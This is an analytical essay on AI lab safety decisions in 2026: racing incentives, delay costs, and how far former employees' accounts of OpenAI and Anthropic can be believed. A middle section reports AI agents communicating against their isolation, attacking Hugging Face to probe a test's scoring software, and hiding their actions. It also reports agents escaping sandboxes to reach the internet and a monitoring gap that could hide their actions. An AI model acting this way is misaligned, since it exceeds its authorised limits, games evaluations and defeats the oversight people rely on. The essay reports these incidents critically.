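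If both labs are careful, each wins half the time. Winning is then worth 90 percent of 100, or 90, and losing is worth 90 percent of 40, or 36, so each lab can expect 63 on average. If a lab rushes against a careful rival, it always wins and can expect 70. If the rival rushes, the lab can expect 49 by rushing too and 28 by being careful. So both labs rush, each can expect 49 instead of 63, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10 to 30 percent.

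The result depends on how little the labs trust each other. If each scored the other's success at 60, a lab facing a careful rival would get 72 by being careful and 70 by rushing. Both would then be careful, as long as each expected the other to be.

If each lab also expects a private gain worth 10 points from building the first successful AI, a lab scores 76.5 by being careful and 77 by rushing, so both rush again. Money can therefore lead a lab to rush when it would otherwise have been careful. At the original level of distrust, though, both labs would rush even without that gain.

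These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and each chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

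A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The score of 40 out of 100 in the two-lab example corresponds to an enmity of 0.6.

Suppose no team knows how able it or anyone else is, and all have chosen the same level of safety. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety further when the gain equals the cost:

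*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With a maximum ability of 1 and an enmity of 0.6, two teams choose a safety level of 0.83, so the chance of disaster is about 17 percent. With five teams, it is about 67 percent. If two teams reduce their enmity to 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

In the model's terms, Shaya Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic has too low an opinion of its competitors is about enmity. But the model has only one winner and one decision, while real labs release new AI systems every few months and can respond to each other. It also assumes that safety always slows a lab down, although protecting an AI system from theft may help a company keep its lead. The model makes it plausible that a lab could race without greed, but only evidence from inside a lab can show that one did.

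### What a delay costs

Consider a company with revenue of $70 billion a year and a new model that would add 10 percent to it. The 10 percent is an assumption. The model would bring in $7 billion a year, so holding it back for eight weeks would forgo about $1.1 billion:

$70 billion × 10% × 8/52 ≈ $1.1 billion

The assumed annual revenue of $70 billion is realistic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual rate was near $70 billion. The later report of $50 billion for OpenAI would reduce the cost of the delay to about $0.8 billion. The 10 percent may be too low, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. At 30 percent, the same delay would cost $3.2 billion in sales. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, because the company would also save the cost of running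 the model for customers.

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures that thezvi quotes. It could pay the $1 billion cost of the delay with less than 1 percent of that.

The delay looks much worse to someone who is worried about rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An eight-week delay would use up about 60 percent of a three-month lead. So an executive who fears a rival has a strong reason to refuse the delay, even though lost sales alone would be a fairly weak one. In practice the two concerns overlap, because a company that loses its lead will also lose customers.

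### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of 2026 offer a partial test of the four explanations. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

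The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's report says the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* adds that OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies over the summer and tried to hide what they had done. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, described their joint investigation as brief.

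OpenAI gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face and took a week to work out what its own agents had done. This fits haste and poor organisation much better than a decision to put revenue first. However, commercial pressure can also cause haste. If engineers had asked for another month to secure the test and a manager had refused because a launch was due, the weak security would have been a business decision.

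### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI announced in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also briefly kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Nolan, OpenAI later told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

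In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

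The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so OpenAI did real work during the pause. But METR and Redwood reported separately that in an earlier review they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

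Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company changed its mind after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's sales ran behind plan that autumn. The missing model may not have caused the shortfall, but a company that cared only about this year's revenue would have been tempted to release it.

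### Publishing the pretraining losses

In November OpenAI published the perplexity losses that Zarkesh welcomed. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the probability a model typically gave the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76.

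Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants the labs to agree on a limit they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

Armstrong and his co-authors' model gives a reason to worry about this. When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster rises from 17 percent when the teams have no information about ability to 48 percent when they have all of it. A lab that learns a rival is just behind has a reason to hurry. But Armstrong and his colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and Pachocki published the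 figures to get an agreement.

The disclosure counts against the view that fear of rivals explains everything, because it helps rivals. Self-interest could still have played a part. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for making a real sacrifice, but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same even though almost three years separate them. OpenAI made most of its progress in that time in later stages of training, which a limit on perplexity would not restrict. OpenAI was also still raising money around this time, and a graph of accelerating progress was unlikely to deter investors.

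### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also had failures that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The company then postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

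Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. The transfers may cost Anthropic more than the delay, because those people would otherwise be improving its products or training methods.

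Anthropic's pause is only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with security by January. In early December, Anthropic's pause was still in effect, while OpenAI's training pauses had ended.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic postponed a model that customers were not yet expecting and kept selling new ones, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

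The same blog is less convincing when it treats the delay as old news because the October prospectus had already mentioned it. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, the blog's writer accepts that Anthropic did move something.

### Conscience or reputation

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did not start training in November, though the profit motive favored doing both, so the claim that profit always wins is too strong. But a company can also be careful because an accident would be bad for business. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

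Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a 10 percent fall in its value would cost shareholders $150 billion. If an eight-week delay reduced the chance of such a fall by one percentage point, it would save them $1.5 billion on average, more than the $1.1 billion in lost sales. A chief executive who cared only about profit might therefore choose the delay.

Profit could explain the timing. OpenAI's pauses followed an attack that had already embarrassed it, and it is preparing to list its shares. Anthropic chose to delay pretraining before its own listing and publicised the decision afterwards. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's essay, though an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy.

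But timing alone is weak evidence. The labs launched models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any safety announcement would have come close to a launch or a funding round. An honest company would also tighten its security after discovering that it was bad.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, is harder to explain as a response to scandal. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It did this before the attack on Hugging Face and before it filed confidentially for its listing in June. But it may already have been preparing to file, and telling the public that a model is too dangerous to release is an effective way to advertise its power.

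In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. This seems about right. The company gave up part of its lead with Mythos, then relaxed its data retention rule for some customers when the rule proved unpopular.

Amodei might not mind if reputation explained some of this restraint, because his strategy relies on companies caring about their reputations. He says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. If he is right, concern for reputation can make even a selfish company safer.

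Concern for reputation works best, though, for dangers that outsiders can see and blame on a particular company. Customers noticed when agents broke into Hugging Face, but they can't tell when a lab hasn't run a test. Concern for reputation also gives little protection against AI killing everyone, since, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically.

### Records that could separate the explanations

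Neither company has to publish most of the evidence that would help here. An investigator would learn the most from these records:

- Refused requests for chips, staff or testing time, with the managers' reasons. If OpenAI gave the chips that its alignment team wanted to ChatGPT, revenue becomes the likelier explanation. If it used them for a research model with no launch date, fear of a rival does.
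- The papers that executives read before they chose a launch date. These might contain a forecast of lost sales, a guess about a competitor's next release, or neither.
- Executives' private estimates of the risk, with dates. Low estimates from before a decision would support honest disagreement. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press counts against it, at least at the two labs where he worked.
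- Warnings that staff gave before an incident. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed how weakly it isolated its agents, the company was disorganised. If engineers had warned their managers, the managers' reasons for going ahead matter more.
- Anthropic's original training schedule and the messages in which it moved the date, along with any advice from its bankers about how investors would react.

A court could order a company to hand over such records, and an evaluator with enough access might see some of them. Anthropic's decision in January may also be informative. If its security isn't ready and a competitor has just released a better model, a longer delay would be expensive, and Anthropic would no longer have a share sale to protect. If it starts on time, outsiders won't know whether it had finished the security work or had decided not to wait for it.

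## How far former employees can speak and be believed

Outsiders can't see most of the records that would explain a lab's decisions, so they depend on what its staff tell them. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and then criticised it in public risked losing much of what they had earned there.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who join a young technology company often accept a lower salary in return for equity, a stake in the company that could be worth millions if it succeeds. They earn it gradually. A researcher whose $2 million stake vests evenly over four years owns half of it after two years and normally keeps that half when she leaves. OpenAI used to grant an unusual kind of equity, a unit that gave its holder a capped share of profits. It switched to standard stock units in January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive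 Compensation* (2026).

OpenAI's departing staff risked losing all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or signed it and later broke its terms, according to Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement and whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes. She wrote that the agreement barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had pressed people to sign within a week of leaving, according to HITB's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024). Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

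A promise like this, called a non-disparagement agreement, goes further than a promise to keep secrets because it also covers opinions and publicly known facts. A former safety researcher who said that one of OpenAI's published safety reports was thin could have lost her equity without revealing anything confidential. Because people who signed had to keep the agreement secret, the public could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she was protecting her equity. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were happy with its safety work.

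Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. Quartz reported that he lost his equity as a result, and The New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts may be roughly right, since Kokotajlo believed he was giving up the money, and OpenAI withdrew the threat a month later.

OpenAI withdrew it in stages. Sam Altman apologised after Vox published its first story, writing that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have", according to Gizmodo. Vox then published leaked company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, including one from April 2023 with Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. But the terms were in the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled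 OpenAI's equity, so they were not just the work of the personnel department.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now" (report carried by NBC Los Angeles). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. According to Quartz, it excluded anyone whose agreement was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI did not say how many people that left out, but senior staff, who usually know the most, are the most likely to negotiate such terms.

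William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, noticed another gap. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so employees could sell only when the company arranged a sale. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders complained that OpenAI had not said whether it might permanently exclude its critics from those sales, which would leave them with equity they could never sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in future sales.

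### The Right to Warn letter

Former employees could now say that OpenAI was careless, but they still could not reveal confidential facts that might prove it. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the labs to loosen that restriction too. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI are not yet regulated. For example, an employee who reports that a manager skipped a safety test may not be protected if no law required the test.

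They made four requests of every advanced AI company:

1. Don't ban criticism about risks, and don't punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. Staff should be able to verify that it really is anonymous.
3. Let staff raise such concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
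4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Where no adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should remain free to go to the public.

Four current OpenAI employees signed, all of them anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name.

Saunders explained why the signatories treated trade secrets separately. A trade secret could help a competitor copy a model, but a company can define confidential information much more broadly, as anything that isn't public. He imagined a company whose staff openly tell each other they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside would break confidentiality but wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

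Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, had some sympathy with the letter but thought it a serious mistake. He objected publicly that it would let safety staff disclose a lab's secrets whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous even if they meant well. For example, an employee might publish a model's answers about biological weapons to prove that its safeguards were weak, and someone who wanted such a weapon could read them.

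Achiam's objection is strongest against the fourth request. Saunders interpreted the request as covering all confidential information related to a concern, which by his own definitions includes trade secrets. The signatories also evidently believed that no adequate channel existed yet, so staff could have gone public immediately. But the signatories asked people not to release confidential information unnecessarily. In Saunders' example of good practice, an employee reports a concern, waits 30 days without getting an answer, and only then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. An expert body that could hear secrets without publishing them would remove most of the danger that worried Achiam, though somebody would still have to decide whether the company's answer was good enough.

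Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was disappointed by how little the signatories revealed. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed to The New York Times that it had run such a test in India, so Kokotajlo's only checkable claim held up better than the denial. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin.

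In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements with staff to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors. The Washington Post reported that they accused OpenAI of requiring staff to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any rewards the SEC can pay informants. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to do so. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding, so the complaint remains an allegation, though people could check it by reading the contracts.

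### Earlier dismissals

An employer can also silence people by firing one of their colleagues. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until December 2020. She had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying and criticised the company in an email to colleagues, and Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. She said she had not resigned and had been fired.

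OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes OpenAI used the document as an excuse to punish him for taking concerns about its security to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his dismissal.

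In both cases the employer objected to the person's conduct, while the employee thought the real offence was the warning. Either or both may be right, because a manager already annoyed with a critic may treat a small breach as a large one. The public could at least examine something in each dispute. Gebru and her co-authors published their paper a few months later, so anyone could judge whether it deserved suppression. Aschenbrenner knew which document OpenAI objected to and could describe it.

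### The firing of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Public information about the firings is limited. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation that appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, a practice known as chain-of-thought monitoring. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper urging the industry to preserve it, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, staff at several labs were discussing new designs that would let a model think for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni circulated it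 inside OpenAI, then wrote a similar proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the new proposal before sharing it with him.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records, so Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its head of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property.

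On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki called the report "confused", but within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. OpenAI had good reason to take a leak seriously, because a rival that learns how a model works can copy it. The Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings.

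OpenAI's security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this work, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

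The deleted messages were the best evidence of whether they contained secrets, so losing them hurt both the researchers and OpenAI. People who care about security do delete their messages, so the setting alone is weak evidence of what was in them. But an auditor's main contact inside a company should probably keep a record, because someone may later accuse him of helping the auditor too much or too little.

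About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak wrote that managers told him the firing was over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

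Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what was in it. OpenAI's spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for the firing harder to understand. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the information, or to something else.

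The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees and board members and published the letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to make sure people could still monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. KJZZ reported that the day before publication, a research leader at OpenAI had told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

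OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and said it preferred to keep employment matters private. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. None of the researchers responded to NPR's interview requests. OpenAI later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

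The researchers' suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI simultaneously fired three people who had pressed it on the same issue, and gave them no written reasons. thezvi notes that most outsiders who commented believed the three, largely because of OpenAI's record. He adds that OpenAI reportedly told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. It may have learned to say less, whether or not it had a good case this time.

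Some evidence also favors OpenAI. The company had put Korbak in a sensitive role even though he openly criticized it. He had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but later that month the company announced a completed trial in which METR and Redwood staff had assessed its safety systems from the inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

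Balesni has suggested a third explanation, which he would prefer to a political motive: "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". This fits the circumstances, since OpenAI had just spent a summer dealing with rogue agents and was hunting for a leak. In that case, OpenAI could have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three had betrayed it.

Nobody outside the company knows what information it thinks they mishandled, which rules they broke, or whether it punished other staff who used Signal for work. The source of The Information's story is also unknown. As of early December, none of the three appears to have sued OpenAI or filed a formal complaint. A lawsuit could force the company to explain itself under oath, but they may have decided against one because of the cost, or because a court would examine their conduct too.

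Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, its silence leaves other employees unable to tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might end their careers, so the careful ones will talk to evaluators less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties, though no current employee has said so publicly.

### Money and new employers

On 9 November 2026, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Jacob Coxon, in front of about 200 people at Stanford University, why he still held shares in OpenAI. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied, according to NDTV. Reich told him he could take the moral high ground by giving the shares up. Coxon agreed, but said he would donate the money only if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI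 safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He has not said which organisations, or how much the shares are worth.

The exchange made Coxon look inconsistent, but it's a weak reason to disbelieve him. His OpenAI shares gave him a reason to play down his criticism, because they gain value when investors think well of the company. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that at the same event he asked governments to limit training to 5 percent of AI computing power. That limit would probably make OpenAI worth much less, which counts against the cynical view that he talks of dangerous superintelligence to advertise how powerful the technology is.

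Coxon made a clearer sacrifice at Anthropic. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. People rarely give up that much money for a belief they don't hold, so his sacrifice and Kokotajlo's are good evidence that both men are sincere. But people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so this isn't evidence that either man is right about the danger.

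Some former employees keep their shares because they can't easily sell them, though Coxon did not claim to be in that position. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he thought AI labs were tremendously overvalued, and then described himself as "just stuck" with $700,000 of its equity. He may be wrong about the price, but he was speaking against his own financial interest.

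A new job can influence what former employees say more than shares in their old company do. Jan Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he criticised OpenAI. A researcher who sincerely thought OpenAI careless would also want to work somewhere he considered more careful, so the move alone doesn't show bias. But it is a reason to trust Leike more on things other people can check, such as his team's shortage of chips, than on comparisons between the two companies.

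Critics who join a nonprofit have such interests too. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's rogue agents, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of this money depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. If that influences Redwood at all, it might make its researchers gentler with the labs, though their report on Hugging Face was not gentle.

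### Who speaks and who stays silent

Suppose ten of a lab's 3,000 employees think it is reckless, and all ten resign and say so. The public will hear from them, but from very few of the 2,990 who disagree or have no strong opinion. Ten resignations could therefore come from a careful company with a few unhappy staff or from a careless one where most people are too comfortable to leave. The number of critics is less informative than what each of them saw.

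The July 2026 letter about slowing AI development gives a wider sample, because most of its signers still worked at the labs. Wang counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees, thezvi reports. So concern extends well beyond the few who resign, but on that estimate about nine in ten employees did not sign. Some of them will have disagreed with the letter, and others may have been too busy or too nervous to sign.

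Satisfied employees have financial interests too. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023, Newton noted that the company's commercial prospects could make their equity worth millions. It would be unfair to discount what Coxon says because he owns shares but accept praise from people who own more. Saunders warned that employees' praise "rings hollow" if they can only praise the company in public.

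Secrecy is harder to allow for. Mrinank Sharma may be right that confidentiality stops him from giving details, but a person with nothing to reveal could say the same. The sensible response is to leave the question open rather than assume the hidden facts are terrible. Saunders suggested that an independent body could hear confidential concerns from several people, then announce, without giving the details, that it thinks a company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. Readers would have to trust that body, but they would no longer depend on one former employee's word.

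### A test for an insider's account

Five questions help in weighing a former employee's account. It's best to ask them about each claim separately, because the same person can be reliable about one thing and guessing about another.

- **Did the person see it happen?** A researcher knows whether managers refused her request for chips. She usually doesn't know what they discussed before they refused.
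- **Is the claim specific enough to be wrong?** "The team got less than 20 percent" could turn out to be false. "Safety was not a priority" is much harder to disprove.
- **Does anyone else support it?** Documents are best, followed by people who had no contact with each other. Five people repeating one colleague's story count as one.
- **What does the person gain or lose by saying it?** A claim that costs the speaker money deserves more trust, and so does one that weakens his own argument.
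- **Has the company had a fair chance to answer?** A detailed denial counts for more than a vague one. Silence counts for little if the company could not answer without exposing secrets or an employee's private affairs.

Coxon's claims deserve different amounts of trust. His admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety deserves a good deal, because it concerns his own experience and weakens his case. At Stanford, he said that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave in large numbers, but he offered no meeting or message to support this claim about executives' motives. The delays at both labs also count against it, since they show that the labs did more than talk. He also said that people connected with an AI safety research centre had privately discussed whether an Anthropic-led coup against the US government would benefit the world.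 Grayson's report gives no document or second witness for this, and no reply from the people concerned, so this claim deserves very little weight.

The table applies the questions to two disputes with OpenAI.

| Question | Leike: his team was short of computing power | Balesni, Korbak and Wang: OpenAI fired them over their safety work |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand? | Yes, he led the team | They know what managers told them, but not why the managers decided |
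| Specific? | Fairly; OpenAI had promised a fraction that someone could check | Yes on the meetings and stated reasons; the motive is an inference |
| Support? | About half a dozen people told Fortune that OpenAI never provided the promised amount | The three accounts agree, but the three are allies; no one else has confirmed the motive |
| Interest? | He soon joined a competitor | They need to clear their names to keep working in the field |
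| Reply? | Altman and Brockman did not address the shortage, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions | OpenAI denied the claim and alleged further misconduct, without details |

Leike's claim that his team was short of computing power is well supported. His move to Anthropic is a reason for some caution, but it can't explain why so many other people described the same shortage. His broader charge that OpenAI preferred "shiny products" is less well supported, because it depends on why managers refused the team's requests.

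The researchers' claim of retaliation is plausible but unproven. Their account of the meetings is credible, and OpenAI has not disputed that it gave them nothing in writing. But the claim depends on the managers' motives, and the three were not present when those managers made the decision. Support from a current employee or an internal message would make their case much stronger, and OpenAI could strengthen its own by naming a rule and an act that broke it.

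Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it won't. The company could do so without publishing anything, or show its findings to a lawyer both sides trust. The researchers also asked it to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI can write those rules without discussing the dismissals, and its remaining researchers need them before they next talk to an evaluator.

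## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

Balesni, Korbak and Wang sent their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members, who can overrule its managers. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, whereas directors at most companies answer to shareholders. The charity's own directors have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit, so if a charity can restrain any AI company, it should be able to restrain OpenAI.

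### The structure of 2019

The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. In 2019, the directors created a company to take investors' money but kept full control of it. They could dismiss its chief executive, stop a product or pay investors nothing. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money almost as a donation. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

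OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $400 million, she would keep it all, even though that is 40 times her investment.

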